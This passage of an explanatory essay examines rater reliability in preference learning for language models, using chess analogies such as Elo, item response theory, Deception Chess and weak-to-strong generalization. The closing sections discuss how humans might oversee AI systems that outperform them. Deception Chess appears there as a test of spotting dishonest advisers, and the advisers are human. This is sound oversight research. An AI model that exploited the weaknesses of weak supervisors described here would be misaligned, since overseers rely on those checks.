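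That is a rough yardstick. Suppose the experts prefer the stronger model in 35 of 50 comparisons, so μ is about 0.7, and a user prefers it 58% of the time. The user's η is then 0.08/0.2 = 0.4. But with only 50 labels, μ could plausibly be anywhere from 0.57 to 0.83, so η could range from 0.24 to its maximum of 1. The ranking of users is more reliable, because it doesn't depend on μ if they all ask similar questions. But a user would still look inattentive if the weaker model served their needs better.

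A higher g also doesn't always make a rater more useful. Under the formula, one comparison gives g² · P · (1 − P) information about the quality gap. When two answers are equally good, a rater with g = 2 provides four times as much information as one with g = 1. When the gap is 3, the rater with g = 2 almost always picks the better answer, which reveals little about how much better it is, and the rater with g = 1 provides more than four times as much information.

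### Do some kinds of people rate more reliably?

*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) estimates raters' rationality from their characteristics. The data are 42,306 comparisons derived from PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries scored answers by various language models. The model sets each rater's rationality, g, to a weighted sum of traits such as age, education and experience with language models. The weights are fitted together with one reward function shared by all raters.

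The table gives some of the effects. To show their size, the last column gives the chance that a rater chooses the better answer when the gap is one unit, assuming g = 1 for a rater in the baseline group. For the baseline rater, this chance is 73.1%.

| Trait | Change in g | Chance of choosing the better answer |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 55–64 | +0.283 | 78.3% |
| Somewhat familiar with language models | +0.203 | 76.9% |
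| Located in the US | +0.158 | 76.1% |
| Male | +0.053 | 74.1% |
| Fluent in English | +0.009 | 73.3% |
| Unsure whether they have used a language model directly | −0.079 | 71.5% |

All these effects are statistically significant, but most are small, and fluency in English makes almost no difference. The confidence intervals are probably too narrow because they treat the comparisons as independent. Each person supplied 28 comparisons on average, and a person's unusual tastes would affect all of them.

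The effects may also not measure accuracy. Without an outside measure of quality, a high g means only that a group's choices closely follow the shared reward function. Suppose seven raters always prefer short answers and three always prefer thorough ones. The fit scores short answers higher and gives the three a negative g. Liu, Lu and Sun describe a rater with g at or below zero as non-expert or even adversarial, but these three have made no mistakes. In chess, a player who consistently chose the move the engine rated worse would almost certainly be making mistakes, because players agree on the goal.

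Liu, Shi and Sun also object that one number per rater is too few. A programmer may judge code well and medical advice badly. Some newer models therefore let g vary with the type of question, while others give each person or group a separate reward function. The second approach can represent the three raters who like thorough answers, but someone then has to decide whose preferences the language model should follow, which more data can't settle. Liu, Shi and Sun list an average, a subgroup's preferences, each individual's preferences and a robust compromise as possible targets.

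### Training on the more reliable ratings

In standard practice, a comparison that splits five raters three to two counts as much as a unanimous one. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) tried to correct this in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*. They estimate how often each rater answers "a", "b" or "tie" for each possible true answer. Since nobody knows the true answers, they start with a guess, use it to estimate the raters' reliability, use those estimates to improve the guess, and repeat. They then drop the pairs that come out as ties and give less weight to those on which reliable raters disagree. With five equally reliable raters, a three-to-two split gets a weight of 0.51 and a unanimous vote gets 0.88.

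They tested this on two datasets of over 10,000 comparisons each, using methods that train the language model directly on those comparisons, without a separate reward model. The table shows how often the trained models beat an older version of GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult questions. Before this training, Llama 3 won 36.9% of the time and Qwen 2.5 won 74.4%.

| Method and dataset | Model | Standard training | With reliability |
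|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, MultiPref | Llama 3 | 43.7% | 46.6% |
| DPO, MultiPref | Qwen 2.5 | 78.2% | 77.1% |
| SimPO, HelpSteer2 | Llama 3 | 6.1% | 26.1% |
| SimPO, HelpSteer2 | Qwen 2.5 | 56.7% | 64.9% |

The new method improved results in 32 of 36 test comparisons, but only 15 of the improvements were statistically significant, and 10 of those involved SimPO. In the SimPO rows above, standard training had made the models much worse, and the new method recovered only part of the loss. The gains for DPO were modest. A simpler filter, which removed the comparisons raters felt least confident about, achieved about half of Llama 3's gain in the first row.

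The method has no outside check on reliability either. It counts raters as reliable when they agree with the inferred consensus, so if most of them share a mistake, the few who avoid it look unreliable. Another problem is that HelpSteer2 doesn't record who gave each rating, so Huang and colleagues used each rating's place in the list as a stand-in for the rater's identity.

### The rater or the comparison?

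In chess endgames, the difficulty of the position predicted blunders far better than the player's rating did. Similarly, the difficulty of a comparison could predict rating errors better than the rater's skill does. Huang and colleagues' results are weak evidence for this. Simple voting found ties in about 12% of the pairs, while their method found them in 29% of one dataset and 32% of the other. Much of the disagreement among raters may therefore come from pairs with no clear winner, whoever rates them.

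Test designers have a standard way to separate the two causes, called item response theory. Its simplest version, the Rasch model, gives each person an ability and each question a difficulty:

P(correct) = σ(ability − difficulty).

This is Elo's formula with the question's difficulty in place of the opponent's rating. Someone guessing between two answers is right half the time, so one can use 0.5 + 0.5 · σ(ability − difficulty) instead. The table applies this to two imaginary raters.

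| Rater's ability | Easy (−2) | Medium (0) | Hard (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94% | 75% | 56% |
| 1 | 98% | 87% | 63% |

As with Anna and Ben, the weaker rater can look far more accurate if she gets the easier comparisons. The model can correct for this as long as enough raters judge some of the same comparisons. We can also use it to measure how much difficulties and abilities vary. If difficulties vary much more, the choice of comparison matters more than the choice of rater.

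Regan and Biswas, in *Psychometric Modeling of Decision Making Via Game Play*, treat a chess game as a test of this kind. Each position is a question, and the legal moves are the possible answers. The share of best moves is the score without partial credit, and the total loss is the number of points dropped when partial credit is given. They describe Regan's model, with its sensitivity and consistency parameters, as an extension of Rasch's, but it has no separate difficulty for each position. They infer difficulty from the loss the model expects there, which depends on the player as well as the position. They hoped to find a measure that depends only on the position, such as how much the engine's scores swing as it searches deeper. A move that looks good until the engine searches deeper is like a plausible wrong answer to a tricky test question.

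The Bradley–Terry formula can't represent tricky comparisons. It has a kind of difficulty built in, because a small quality gap makes the choice hard, but it treats every large gap as easy to see. Suppose one of two long proofs contains a fatal error on page 40, and raters prefer the correct proof only 60% of the time. With g = 1, the formula gives a gap of ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41, so the reward model learns that the two proofs are nearly equal. One could add a visibility factor, v, and write

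P = σ(g · v · (r_a − r_b)).

But a gap of 0.41 that everyone sees and a gap of 4.1 with v = 0.1 both give 60%. In chess, the engine would show that the gap is large. A computer check could do the same for proofs, but nothing comparable exists for most questions people ask a chatbot.

Regan and Biswas also doubt their own model's assumption that raising a move's true value never makes people less likely to play it. They mention the saying among chess players that weaker players prefer weaker moves. By analogy, an inexperienced rater might prefer a confident wrong answer to a correct one with the necessary qualifications.

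None of these studies of raters measures how much of their error comes from the rater and how much from the comparison. Huang and colleagues write that their reliability scores account for difficulty, but in their model a rater's chance of error is the same for every pair with the same true answer. MultiPref has 227 identified raters and several ratings per pair, so someone could estimate a difficulty for each pair and compare how much pairs vary with how much raters vary. That would explain disagreement, but explaining error would also require comparisons with known answers. One PRISM question, about who the president of South Africa is, has a known answer, but most requests for advice or a poem don't.

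### When people disagree with the engine

People also rate chess moves, and their ratings can be compared with an engine's scores. *Hallucinations on the Board* tests whether language models' commentary correctly identifies good and bad moves. It leaves out 60 of its 325 positions because the move played lost between 10 and 20 points of winning chances. In this range, according to the paper, human annotators routinely disagree with the engine, often for sound practical reasons. The paper gives no figures for how often they disagree.

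The paper calls these moves marginal, but from a level position they lose about 110 to 230 centipawns. A rater may still be right to approve of one, because a move can be an error under perfect play and still be the best choice for a particular player, as in the earlier example of exchanging queens. Anyone who used the engine to measure the rater's accuracy would count that approval as a mistake and set g too low. So even in chess, the engine is the right standard only if the rater is judging how good a move is under perfect play.

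Four players, rated 1800 to 2200 in blitz on Lichess, also checked 50 statements from the commentaries for the paper. Although they could see the board and the engine's analysis, pairs of players agreed on only 73% to 91% of the statements. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.285. That figure looks worse than it is, because most of the selected statements were probably false, so two players would often agree by chance. The players also had to decide whether to pass statements that were mostly correct, so they could disagree about standards as well as facts.

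Access to an engine can still make a rater more accurate. On 29 statements that all four players had confidently rejected, the language model GPT-5.4 missed 48% of the errors when it judged alone and 21% when it could use an engine and other chess tools.

### Judging a move and choosing one

Raters judge what someone else has produced, and Salant and Spenkuch's results suggest that this can be harder than choosing a move oneself. In their endgames, players missed a win in about 6% of decisions, while people in a separate experiment misjudged 31% of the winning and losing moves they were shown. The two figures come from different people and conditions, so they aren't directly comparable. But a gap makes sense because about three quarters of the legal moves were winning, and a player needed to find only one that she understood, whereas a rater has to judge whichever move she is shown.

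*Deception Chess* reports a small test of a task between playing and rating, in which a weak player chooses among moves that stronger players recommend. In the first game, Alex, who played at a level of roughly 800 to 900, had three advisers at around 1500 to 1600. One was honest and the other two secretly wanted Alex to lose. The opponent was a chess program that the organiser estimated at 1200 to 1300.

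Alex won. By Elo's formula, a player rated 400 points lower has an expected score of only 0.09, so the advice probably helped, although the ratings are rough guesses and the program played badly. Alex found it much easier to judge whether a suggested move was good than to think of a good one, and avoided moves that seemed risky. But Alex was 70% confident that one of the dishonest advisers was the honest one.

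That adviser had given mostly good advice to build trust, then ran out of time to exploit it. When the honest adviser recommended a queen move, the dishonest one invented a worry that the queen would be trapped. The engine later showed the worry was justified, so the lie saved Alex from a serious mistake. Anyone who judged the advisers by their record of good advice would therefore have trusted the wrong person.

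In the second game, a newcomer to chess had three advisers rated about 1900 on Chess.com, again one honest and two dishonest. The newcomer was short of time and captured a rook, though the honest adviser called this a horrible blunder, and lost the game. The organiser ran only these two games. One win in two is compatible with almost any success rate, and the games differed in too many ways to show that the wider skill gap caused the loss.

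### Learning from a weaker rater

If AI systems become better than their raters, they will have to learn from labels given by people who know less than they do. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues tested a version of this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), using a weak language model in place of the human rater. They trained stronger models from the GPT-4 family on the weak model's labels for language tasks, chess puzzles and comparisons of chatbot answers.

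They measured success by the share of the performance gap that the student recovered,

(student − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak model).

If the weak model scores 60%, the student 70% and the strong model trained on correct labels 80%, the student has recovered half the gap. Strong students consistently did better than their weak teachers. On the language tasks, GPT-4 recovered about half the gap when trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model. For chess puzzles, the best method was bootstrapping, in which the weak model trains a slightly stronger one, which trains a stronger one still. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF might work poorly for superhuman models without further improvements.

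Later work gives reasons for both the gains and the limits. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) suggests that complementary knowledge may explain the gains. A student that starts at 60% accuracy and learns from a 70% teacher might reach 75%, because each has knowledge the other lacks. The gain depends on the two making different mistakes, as the benefit of voting among chess players does. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits that depend on the weak model's accuracy and how well its confidence matches that accuracy. It also warns against training the strong model for too long, because it then learns the weak model's errors.

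In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) improved the results by discarding doubtful labels. They trained a small network to predict, from the weak model's internal activity, whether its answer was correct. They then trained the student only on the answers this network rated most trustworthy. With a weak model of 0.6 billion parameters, 95% of the chess labels they kept were correct. On chess puzzles, general-knowledge questions and mathematics, students trained on the filtered labels did about as well as students trained on the same number of correct labels, and sometimes better.

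Training on weak labels can work better than training on correct ones, partly because the filter tends to keep easier examples, which may be better to learn from first. Uzunoğlu and colleagues also found that the weak model's answer was sometimes better than the official solution. The students began with little chess skill (every model scored 0% on the puzzles before training), so the experiment provides little evidence about a student that already plays better than its teacher.

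The filter has to be trained on correct answers. For chess, Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained it on puzzles of the same kind with known solutions, and it became less reliable when they applied it to a different kind of task. A company that wanted to filter human ratings this way would need comparisons with agreed answers, which are hard to assemble when raters want different things.
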